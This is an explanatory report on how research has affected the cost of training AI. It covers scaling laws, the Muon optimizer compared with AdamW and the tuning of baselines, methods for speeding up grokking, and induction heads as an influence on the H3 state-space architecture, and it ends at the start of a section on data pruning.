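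Critics within the effective altruism community argue that its members accelerated AI by scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and by publishing evidence that more compute would reliably improve models. Defenders reply that these members took the risks seriously and tried to delay releases, and that it helps to have safety-conscious companies at the frontier. Hoffmann and colleagues instead criticized the "race to train larger and larger models" for wasting compute, and their correction let every developer in the race get more from the same compute budget.

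Publishing the formulas probably sped up progress very little, because someone else would likely have published a usable law within months. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier studies that had found power laws in dataset size, and they mention a paper with similar predictions that appeared just after they finished their own. Some observers believe that other leading laboratories still doubted that scale alone would produce much progress. If so, those laboratories would have taken longer to spend heavily on a model like GPT-3, and OpenAI accelerated the field more by acting on its scaling laws than by publishing them.

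## How much compute do new optimizers save?

The optimizer affects how much a model of a given size learns from its training data. AdamW was the default optimizer for language models for nearly a decade. Its first serious rival is Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Estimates of how much training compute Muon saves range from about a tenth to about half, and one of the lowest comes from the team that tuned AdamW most carefully.

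### How AdamW and Muon update weights

AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient g and one of the squared gradient:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new weight = old weight − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × old weight

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and ε is a tiny constant. The constants β₁ and β₂ control how slowly the averages change. The first average, called momentum, smooths out differences between batches. Dividing by √v evens out the step sizes. AdamW also corrects both averages for starting at zero, so every weight moves by about η on the first step.

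AdamW treats each weight separately, although most weights belong to matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. Muon works on the whole matrix. It keeps one running average M of the matrix's gradient G:

M = μ × old M + G

Any such matrix stretches inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called its singular values. Muon keeps the directions but sets all the singular values to about 1, which is called orthogonalization. The result, O, changes the layer equally in every direction. In Moonshot AI's version, the full step is

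new W = old W − η × (0.2 × √n × O + λ × old W)

where n is the matrix's longer side. For a square matrix, the entries of O have a typical size of 1/√n, so the factor 0.2 × √n brings them to 0.2, about the size of a typical AdamW update. A developer can then reuse a learning rate and weight decay tuned for AdamW. AdamW still trains the embedding, the output layer and the normalization layers.

Suppose a 2 × 2 weight matrix has a first gradient with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). This gradient turns the input (1, 1) into (9, 9) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so plain gradient descent would change the layer's output nine times as much for the first input as for the second. AdamW's first step changes all four weights equally because all four gradients are positive. Its update is the learning rate times a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which doubles (1, 1) but turns (1, −1) into zero, so the layer's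 output for (1, −1) doesn't change. Muon's update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), up to a constant, and changes the output equally for both inputs. Later AdamW steps are usually less uneven because AdamW's running averages combine gradients from many batches.

Calculating singular values exactly is slow on the chips used for training, so Muon approximates the result with Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 9.06 in the example, to get a matrix X. Then it repeats this calculation five times:

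new X = 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

The directions stay the same, and each singular value s becomes 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

| Round | Stronger direction | Weaker direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

One value starts out nine times as large as the other, and they end within about 7% of each other. Jordan and colleagues chose coefficients that raise small values quickly, so the two values don't settle at 1.

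### Where Muon came from

Much of the mathematics comes from Shampoo, an optimizer that Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer published in 2018. Shampoo keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, here called L and R, and uses the update

L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* explains that this formula would set every singular value to exactly 1 if Shampoo used only the current gradient instead of averages. So Muon is close to Shampoo with the averages removed and momentum added. *Towards Guided Descent* (Nagwekar, 2025) reports that Shampoo beat other optimizers in AlgoPerf, a public benchmark of training speed. But Shampoo has to store large extra matrices and calculate their roots. SOAP, a 2024 optimizer based on Shampoo, uses Shampoo's matrices to rotate the gradient, applies Adam's rule and rotates the result back.

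The other source was work on matrix norms, which are ways of measuring a matrix's size. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse asked in 2024 which update of a given size would lower the loss fastest. If size means the largest single entry, the best update moves every weight by the same amount, as Adam does on its first step. If size means the most the matrix can stretch any input, the best update is the orthogonalized gradient. They also suggested calculating it with Newton–Schulz iteration, using methods that numerical analysts had studied around 1970. Both later joined Jordan in developing Muon.

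Jordan's team tested these ideas in public speed contests. In the best known, modded-nanogpt, participants try to train a small GPT-style model to a fixed loss in the least time. *Muon optimizer*, the page for the team's software, reports that Muon improved the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2 model by a factor of 1.35. Muon also cut the record for an image-recognition task from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one processor. Contests offer some protection against weak comparisons, because anyone can enter a better-tuned version of the old method, but they favor methods that work well in runs lasting minutes.

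The orthogonalized update and an efficient way to compute it came from theory. Much of the rest, including the coefficients and the amount of momentum, came from trial and error. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes how Moonshot AI adapted Muon for larger runs. Moonshot added AdamW's weight decay after finding that some weights kept growing and Muon's advantage shrank with scale. It also scaled Muon's updates by a constant, 0.2, based on measurements of AdamW's updates. Using ten Newton–Schulz rounds made the orthogonalization more accurate but didn't improve the model.

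Researchers disagree about why Muon works. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Muon is Not That Special*, report that updates with random or inverted singular values work just as well, which is evidence against the idea that Muon works because it takes equal steps in every direction. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) uses a simplified model of memory to propose that Muon learns rare facts at about the same rate as common ones, but calls the optimizer's theoretical basis "largely obscure".

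### The first measurements

Liu and colleagues trained language models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters at close to the Chinchilla split between size and data. They searched for good AdamW settings and reused them for Muon. Muon matched AdamW's loss with about 52% of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. Their fitted curves were

AdamW loss = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

Muon loss = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

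where C is compute, apparently in petaflop/s-days of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. AdamW's loss falls slightly faster as compute grows, so Muon's advantage narrows. The curves imply a gain of about 2.3 at the smallest budget tested, 2.0 at the largest and 1.4 for a run the size of Apertus. The last figure is very uncertain, since rounding in the published exponents alone would allow anything from about 1.1 to 1.7.

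They also compared Moonlight, their 16-billion-parameter model, with a matching model trained using AdamW. They made the comparison after 1.2 trillion tokens, partway through training and before the learning rate had fallen to its minimum. Moonlight scored 37.2 on HumanEval against 29.3 for the AdamW model, and 19.8 against 16.1 on a mathematics test. The two were almost equal on MMLU, at 60.4 and 60.2, and the AdamW model was ahead on a set of reasoning tasks.

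*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) found a smaller saving. Essential AI trained models with 100 million to 4 billion parameters on web text and Python code, and Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss. That is a gain of 1.11 to 1.18, before counting Muon's extra work at each step. The company also trained 500-million-parameter models at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, using more chips for the larger batches. Across this range, Muon allowed faster training on the same number of chips, or equally fast training on fewer. In larger models, its relative saving in tokens stayed the same or grew as batches got bigger, so a developer with many chips may benefit more from Muon than a small laboratory.

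The company also combined Muon with muP. It searched an 8 × 8 grid of learning rates and weight decays at a width of 256, then searched a smaller grid each time it doubled the width, up to 2,048. The best settings stayed close together across widths, and the team used them to train a model with 3.7 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. The team scaled the hidden layers' learning rate by 1/n, where n is the width, which is the muP rule for AdamW. But its version of Muon multiplies the update by √n, so muP's reasoning seems to imply 1/√n instead. Because the team searched again at each width, a modest error in the rule could easily have gone unnoticed.

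### What happens when the baseline is tuned

A comparison between optimizers depends as much on how well the old one is tuned as on the new one. Suppose well-tuned AdamW reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens and a new optimizer needs 9 billion, a real gain of 1.1x. If the researchers run AdamW at a poor learning rate and it needs 20 billion tokens, they will measure a gain of 2.2x. Tuning AdamW would have saved 10 billion of the 11 billion tokens credited to the new optimizer.

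Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so small errors in loss become large errors in estimated compute savings. On Moonshot's AdamW curve, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.7%. A setting that leaves AdamW's loss 1% too high adds about 20% to the new optimizer's apparent gain.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that many studies had copied the learning rate for their AdamW baseline from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a gain as large as many new optimizers claimed.

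"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" tuned eleven optimizers separately to compare them fairly. The tuning varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until nothing helped. It covered models of 130, 300 and about 500 million parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, but the larger runs retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale. Formulas fitted to these results then predicted good settings for 1.2 billion parameters. As a check, AdamW was also tuned fully at that size, and its loss was within 0.003 of what the predicted settings gave.

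No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest, including Muon and SOAP, all worked on whole matrices, and their speedup fell from 1.3–1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon no longer improved average benchmark scores: it scored 67.0 and AdamW scored 67.2. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that is almost six times the size of the largest model tested, so the prediction is weak evidence that the gain disappears.

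Wen and colleagues found that Muon did best at up to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but SOAP and a related method called Kron overtook it at eight times. Recent open models use about ten times that amount, so Muon may not be the best choice for them even if it beats AdamW. The ranking of optimizers also changed as the learning rate fell near the end of training, which makes Moonshot's mid-training comparison less reliable.

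Moonshot tuned AdamW and gave Muon settings chosen for AdamW, which should have put Muon at a disadvantage, so weak tuning doesn't easily explain Moonshot's gain of 1.9. But the search may have been too narrow. Moonshot's published settings adjust the learning rate and batch size for each model, whereas Wen and colleagues found that AdamW's best warmup and weight decay also change with scale.

Batch size explains some of the other disagreements. In a benchmark from the same period, Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below two AdamW variants that reduce gradient noise. They tuned their small models with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, where noise matters more, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

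### Does the gain last at scale?

Estimates from 2026 differ. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again puts Muon's gain at about 10% for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The Hyperball variant, which holds the size of weight matrices fixed instead of using weight decay, raised the gain to 20–30%, and the gap grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, the variant's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers chose both optimizers' settings by hand. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) gives Muon a gain of 1.55, with a confidence interval of 1.49 to 1.63. That interval reflects only the scatter of the runs around the fitted curve, so it would not account for a badly tuned baseline.

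The tuning problem also affects comparisons between versions of Muon. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a new weight-decay rule that appeared to give a gain of 1.52 over ordinary Muon. Tuning the product of learning rate and weight decay for each version removed most of this gain, although the remainder grew with model size. The best value of that product also rose with model size, and it rose faster for the new rule. Even if both methods are tuned fairly on a small model, using the same settings on a large model can therefore give one method an unfair advantage.

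Nvidia published a much larger comparison in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. On a 30-billion-parameter model, with both optimizers using batches of 25 million tokens, Muon had a lower training loss and fewer spikes than AdamW. It scored higher on mathematics (82.5 against 79.7) and tied on average in coding (62.2). On a 72-billion-parameter model, Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's and did better on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but worse on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The team reused learning rates across optimizers by matching the size of the updates, so it tuned each optimizer less thoroughly than Wen and colleagues did.

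The clearest advantage was at large batch sizes. Muon and SOAP still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Muon could therefore let a developer with enough chips finish sooner even if it saved no compute. Nvidia didn't convert its results into a compute-equivalent gain. Each of its main runs used about 5 × 10²² operations, a sixtieth of the usual formula's estimate for Kimi K2, so even this comparison didn't test the optimizers at the scale of the largest runs.

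Larger models may also need more accurate orthogonalization. Five Newton–Schulz rounds can multiply a very small singular value by at most 3.4445⁵, or about 485, so a value of 0.0001 ends up no higher than 0.05. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracked these values in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that in some late layers they shrank almost in inverse proportion to model size. The usual five rounds would fail in those layers at frontier scale. Nvidia used 16 rounds, and switching to an exact calculation lowered the loss slightly further.

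### Extra work at each step

A gain measured in tokens or steps overstates the saving if each step takes longer. For an n × n matrix, each Newton–Schulz round needs three matrix multiplications, so five rounds take about 30n³ operations. Training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6n²B. The extra work is therefore

extra compute ≈ 5n / B

For Llama 3 405B, with a width of 16,384 and batches of 16 million tokens, this comes to 0.5%. But *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival optimizer, points out that the estimate assumes no chip repeats another's work. Large runs split each matrix across many chips, and in Moonshot's implementation the chips reassemble the matrix and all do the same calculation. Nvidia avoids much of this repetition by giving each chip whole layers to update.

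The delay is easy to see in less optimized software. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on small models and found that Muon did better in every comparison on equal amounts of data. When the researchers measured time instead, AdamW did better on language, because Muon's standard implementation took up more than half the training time. Poor settings also hurt Muon more. A setting picked at random from each optimizer's list gave an expected result 13.7% worse than the best available for Muon, and 7.5% worse for AdamW. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found a similar delay in image-generation models with up to 15 billion parameters. Muon eventually reached a lower loss, but AdamW reached the intermediate levels sooner at all four sizes tested.

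### Which laboratories use Muon

In their September 2025 benchmark, Wen and colleagues could name only one notable large model that used a new optimizer, Kimi K2. Others have followed. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-4.5. Both lists are secondhand. All four models come from Chinese developers that release their models' weights, and developers of closed models rarely publish which optimizer they used. PyTorch, the widely used deep learning library, now includes Muon with a choice of scaling rules, one of them Moonshot's.

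Several competing laboratories have adopted Muon, which suggests that it helps in large runs, since these laboratories can privately compare optimizers at sizes no academic group can afford. Their adoption doesn't show how much compute Muon saves, because a laboratory might also choose it for handling large batches well, or for storing one running average for each matrix weight where AdamW stores two.

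Muon went from a contest on GPT-2-sized models to a trillion-parameter run in about a year, so public work on small models can reach the frontier quickly. But Muon probably sped up AI progress by less than its gain over AdamW suggests, because developers could have used other optimizers instead. In Wen and colleagues' tests, SOAP and Kron were about as fast as Muon on models below 520 million parameters, and Nvidia found a modified SOAP slightly better than Muon at 30 billion. These alternatives would have needed more memory and engineering to run.

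## Has research on grokking led to faster training?

Grokking is a jump in a network's accuracy on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers have shortened the delay by as much as fiftyfold, but they did so in small networks trained under conditions that make the delay long. These results give little reason to expect faster language-model training. Research on induction heads, which also form suddenly during training, has had a better-documented influence on language-model design, although people disagree about how much it mattered.

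### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around at a limit, as hours do on a clock, so 60 + 50 = 13 modulo 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and had to learn the relationships between symbols from the equations in its training data. It had two layers, a width of 128 and about 400,000 parameters, not counting the token embeddings.

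In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. It got almost all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving unseen ones until step 100,000. It took almost a million steps to reach nearly perfect accuracy on the unseen equations.

Power and colleagues turned off weight decay for this run to show how long generalization can take to begin. In another experiment, weight decay more than halved the amount of data that networks needed to generalize, compared with most other changes to training. With more training data, accuracy on unseen equations also lagged less behind accuracy on the training equations.

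Power and colleagues pointed out that grokking can trade compute for data, because a network with fewer examples can still reach perfect accuracy if it trains for longer. But training time rose steeply as they removed data. On a task about combining permutations, when they trained on 25–30% of the table of combinations, each percentage point of data they removed raised the median training time by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make training take five to eight times as long.

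### Why generalization comes late

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) explains how small transformers do modular addition after grokking. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, combines the angles using trigonometric identities, and reads the answer from the result. For example, in addition modulo 97, each unit is 360/97, or about 3.71 degrees, so 60 is at about 222.7 degrees and 50 is at about 185.6. These add up to a full turn plus about 48 degrees, which is the angle for 13.

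The jump in accuracy is sudden, but Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism behind it grows gradually. In their account, the network first memorizes the examples, then forms the general circuit, and finally loses the memorizing parts. They tracked this with progress measures, which are quantities calculated from the weights that change smoothly while accuracy stays flat. Safety researchers would like to use such measures as warnings of new abilities in large models. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This makes it easier to explain a new ability than to predict it.

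One explanation for the delay is weight decay. A network can memorize the training answers or use a general rule. With enough examples, the rule needs smaller weights, because memorizing more examples takes larger weights while the rule's weights can stay the same size. Weight decay therefore favors the rule, but slowly. In Power and colleagues' usual setup, it shrank weights by 0.1% per step, so a weight subject only to this decay would take about 700 steps to halve. Varma and colleagues developed this account in 2023 and used it to predict two new effects, which they then observed. A network that has grokked can go back to memorizing if training continues on too little data, and a network trained on a borderline amount of data can generalize late and only partly.

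Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, instead start from lazy learning, in which a network fits its data while its internal features hardly change. They argue that grokking happens under three conditions:

- The network's initial features suit the task badly.
- There is enough data to generalize eventually, but not so much that training and test loss fall together.
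- The network starts out lazy, and so learns better features only later.

The two explanations are compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase in which the network fits the data with its initial features, then a slow phase in which it moves towards a solution with better features. Weight decay can start or speed up the slow phase.

But grokking does not always require weight decay or shrinking weights. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) produced grokking without weight decay in networks whose weights grew substantially as the networks generalized. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal link between weight size and delayed generalization unclear, and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still treats the length of the delay as unresolved.

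### Methods that shorten the delay

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, suggested that the quickly changing part of the gradient leads to memorization and the slowly changing part to generalization. Their method strengthens the slow part before the optimizer uses the gradient:

new gradient = gradient + λ × average of the last w gradients

The researchers tested Grokfast on multiplication modulo 97 with a transformer of 423,000 parameters. The ordinary run took 39,890 steps to reach 95% accuracy on unseen equations. With λ = 5 and w = 100, Grokfast took 2,940 steps, 13.6 times fewer. Adding weight decay reduced this to about 790 steps, which is where the fiftyfold figure comes from. That figure apparently compares a run with both Grokfast and weight decay to one with neither, although the same weight decay without Grokfast made training unstable.

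Storing 100 past gradients also made each step 2.4 times slower, so training was only about 20 times faster overall. A second version of Grokfast avoids most of this slowdown by keeping one running average of past gradients instead. On a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits, it shortened the delay by a factor of 22 and raised final accuracy from 89.8% to 91.2%.

Prieto and colleagues traced the delay to the loss function. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss just by making all its logits larger. For example, logits of 2 and 0 for the right and wrong answers give a loss of 0.127. Doubling them to 4 and 0 lowers the loss to 0.018 without changing the network's answer. In their experiments, updates to the output layer soon mostly enlarged the logits, so the network learned little that would help with new examples.

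If the logits grow far enough, learning stops altogether. Suppose the right answer's logit is 20 higher than every other. In the softmax, each wrong answer then adds only about 0.000000002 to a sum of 1, and 32-bit arithmetic drops anything below about 0.0000001. The computed loss is exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the right answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. They prevented it by replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

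s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1 / (1 − x) if x < 0

With this change, networks grokked without weight decay on tasks where they had previously only memorized. A second change removed the delay itself. Here w stands for all the weights and g for their gradient:

new g = g − ((w · g) / (w · w)) × w

This method removes the part of the gradient that only makes the weights larger or smaller. If the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (1, 2), the new gradient is (−0.32, 0.24), which is at right angles to the weights. On subtraction modulo 113, a one-layer transformer trained this way reached 100% accuracy on unseen equations within 400 steps.

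Changing the optimizer can also help. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) compared Muon with AdamW on small arithmetic tasks and a parity task. On average, networks grokked after 103 passes through the data with Muon and 153 with AdamW, making Muon about 1.5 times as fast. The paper used typical settings for AdamW, which raises the same question about the baseline as in the language-model comparisons.

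Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, retested the claim on a one-layer transformer. At a learning rate of 0.001, Muon reached 95% accuracy on addition in about 1,860 steps, while AdamW took about 2,370. The gain came from orthogonalization, not from Muon's scaling of updates to fit the matrix. But at 0.003, AdamW took 838 steps and Muon 881, so raising AdamW's learning rate saved many more steps than switching to Muon. On subtraction, standard Muon was slower, with 8,925 steps against 5,850.

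Wang also found that the ranking depended on how speed was measured. Some networks reached 95% accuracy and then fell back, especially under AdamW. When measured by the steps needed to reach 95% and stay there, Muon was still ahead at the higher learning rate, with about 6,630 steps against 7,770. A version of Muon with one Newton–Schulz round instead of five reached 95% sooner than standard Muon, but its accuracy later collapsed in six of eight runs, at one point to 23%. Papers that report only when accuracy first reaches 95% can therefore make an unstable method look fast.

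### Why a large speedup may not carry over

A method that only removes the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing can't save more time than that delay takes. In Lee and colleagues' ordinary run, accuracy on the training equations reached 95% after about 410 steps, and accuracy on unseen equations took 97 times as long to get there, so there was room for an enormous speedup. In language-model pretraining, the network sees most of its text only once or a few times, so its training loss can fall only if it gets better at predicting new text. Training loss and loss on unseen text therefore fall more or less together, which leaves little or no delay to remove.

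Researchers can also create or remove the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking in tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that conventional tasks show the delay only if the model "goes through a special treatment", such as starting with unusually large weights. Prieto and colleagues removed the delay in modular addition by changing only how they presented the numbers. Instead of a list of 113 entries, all zero except one, they gave the network a random 14-digit binary code for each number, which made memorizing harder. Accuracy on training and unseen equations then rose together.

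*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) interprets grokking as a special case of poor initialization, since smaller initial weights can put the network in the feature-learning regime from the start. Language-model developers already choose initial weights carefully and use weight decay, and muP is partly meant to keep features changing in wide networks. Developers may therefore already have most of the benefit of these remedies.

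Softmax collapse is also less likely in pretraining. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, so a network can become almost certain of it, but nobody can be certain of the next word in most text. However, *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) shows that standard functions in JAX and Optax, two widely used libraries, can return zero for both the loss and the right answer's gradient, and provides replacements that stay accurate. This error might matter more when developers repeatedly train a large model on a small dataset that it can learn almost perfectly.

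*Agentic Large Language Models* argues that grokking is relevant to language models because high-quality human text is running out. If a model could move from memorization to understanding through much longer training on the same text, developers could keep improving models without new data. This is a suggestion, not an experimental result. In the original grokking experiment, it took a lot of extra training to make up for a little missing data. Much of what a language model learns also can't be inferred from other examples, as a missing sum can be from other sums. For example, no amount of extra training will let a model infer a person's birthday from other people's.

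### Looking for grokking in language models

Two studies have looked for delayed generalization in pretraining, and both had to redefine it first.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorized once its loss became and stayed low. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common-sense questions and specialist knowledge. Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized enough passages, and mathematics and code required many more than the other two areas. The model memorized different passages at different times, and the researchers write that grokking of most of the data at once "cannot be found in LLM pretraining".

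Li and colleagues do report "local" grokking. They grouped training passages by when the model memorized them, grouped test questions by when its answers became consistently correct, and then paired groups with similar content. In the pairs they show, accuracy jumped well after the training loss had leveled off. But sorting questions by when the model learned to answer them largely guarantees a jump in each group. "Memorized" also has a different meaning here, since the loss on a passage can become low before the model has trained on it. They acknowledge that earlier work might have counted this as generalization.

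They propose a way to monitor training. In a mixture-of-experts model, each input follows a path through the experts in successive layers. As training continued, different inputs took more similar paths, even after their loss had stopped falling. Two measures of this change correlated strongly with benchmark scores. Developers could use them to check progress without fine-tuning and testing every checkpoint. This would save some evaluation compute but wouldn't make the model learn faster.

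In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used a narrower test. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and identified the shortest phrase that captures the contrast. They counted a pair as seen if that phrase appeared in the pretraining text, and as unseen otherwise. In all five areas of grammar tested, the models learned to handle the unseen pairs later than the seen ones. This test is closer to the original meaning of grokking because it separates what the model has seen from what it hasn't. But a model could be expected to learn familiar phrases first, and the lag isn't necessarily wasted training that a better optimizer could remove.

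### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described how attention heads called induction heads form suddenly, early in the training of ordinary language models. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" comes up again, an induction head uses the earlier occurrence to raise the probability that "Curie" comes next. This takes two attention layers. A head in the first layer adds information to each token about the token before it, and a head in the second attends to a token whose preceding token matches the current one.

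As these heads formed, the models also became much better at in-context learning, which is using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most of this ability. They had strong causal evidence for this in small models, but mostly correlational evidence in large ones.

Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this idea to improve state-space models. A state-space layer reads text in order and updates a running summary called the state:

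new state = A × old state + B × input

output = C × new state + D × input

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. The compute for state-space layers grows almost linearly, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested them on two artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues for the link between such tasks and in-context learning. The induction-head task asks for the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. Associative recall requires remembering several pairs, so after "x 7 y 4 x" the right answer is 7.

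Existing state-space models did badly on both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not remember a token that followed a particular event or compare tokens across the sequence, so they designed a layer called H3 to do both. One state-space component keeps the most recent tokens by shifting them along one place at each step, and another can hold a token for the rest of the text. The layer multiplies the components' outputs by other signals computed from the input, which lets it compare tokens and select what to store and retrieve.

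The team then trained models with about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is lower for better models.

| Architecture | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
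| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | (attention in every layer) |

H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers outperformed the transformer. Larger hybrids, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, also had lower perplexity than transformers of similar size. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

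Hyena, a 2023 architecture, built on H3 and also drew on the induction-head work. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, then developed Mamba with Albert Gu. Mamba simplified the H3 design and let the state's updates depend on the current token. Hybrids such as Falcon-H1 now combine attention with layers descended from Mamba.

### Did the induction-head work make the difference?

Among people who work on AI safety, some saw H3 as the first concrete example of interpretability research speeding up AI. Skeptics replied that architecture papers often credit interpretability, but that none of the resulting designs had improved the best models or kept their advantage at larger scale. The later spread of hybrid architectures weakens the point about scale, but it doesn't settle how much credit research on induction heads deserves.

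Fu and colleagues' results give mixed support to their diagnosis of what state-space models lacked. Without attention, H3's perplexity was 3.0 points lower than that of Gated State Spaces, which supports the diagnosis. With two attention layers in each, the difference was only 0.2. The Gated State Spaces hybrid also beat the transformer, so most of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the transformer didn't depend on H3. This makes sense, because attention can already recall and compare tokens. The artificial tasks were also an imperfect guide to performance on real text, where S4D did worse than Gated State Spaces despite doing better on both tasks.

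Much of the design also came from other sources. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and co-authors, and they describe H3 as loosely inspired by linear attention, an earlier form of attention that needs less compute than the standard one. FlashConv, the algorithm that made their state-space layers train faster on graphics processors, came from work on hardware efficiency.

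Research on induction heads probably influenced H3, since it gave the team a reason to believe that two toy tasks mattered for real language. But researchers already had a recall test and a strong incentive to find out why state-space models did badly at language, so they would probably have found the same weakness without the induction-head work, perhaps somewhat later.

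## Have data studies made training cheaper?

In published experiments, better training data has saved at least as much compute as better optimizers have. However, most of the largest gains are in benchmark scores and came from filters that developers tuned against benchmarks. The best-known theory of data selection predicted much larger gains than it has produced on web text.

### The theory of pruning

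Loss falls slowly as a dataset grows because a new random example mostly repeats information in earlier ones. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked how fast error could fall if developers pruned their data, removing the least useful examples before training.

They analyzed a perceptron, a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no depending on the sign. A "teacher" perceptron labels random examples and a "student" learns from them. How hard an example is depends on its margin:

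margin = label × (weights · inputs)

where the label is +1 or −1. An example with a large margin is far from the boundary between yes and no, so it is easy. With randomly chosen examples, the student's error falls as 1/P, where P is the number of examples, so cutting the error tenfold takes ten times the data. With the best pruning, error can fall exponentially, so that every extra thousand examples might halve it.

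Pruning keeps error falling faster than 1/P, where P is the number of training examples, only if developers prune a larger fraction as the original dataset grows. If they always keep the same fraction, error drops quickly at first but then returns to the 1/P curve. Pruning can reduce the compute needed for training, but developers still have to collect a large dataset first.

Which examples are best to keep depends on how much data there is. With little data, the student should learn from easy examples, which show roughly where the boundary lies. Hard examples add finer detail, but a student trained only on them tends to overfit. With plenty of data, the student learns the basics anyway, so it is better to keep the hard examples. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained an image classifier on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures.

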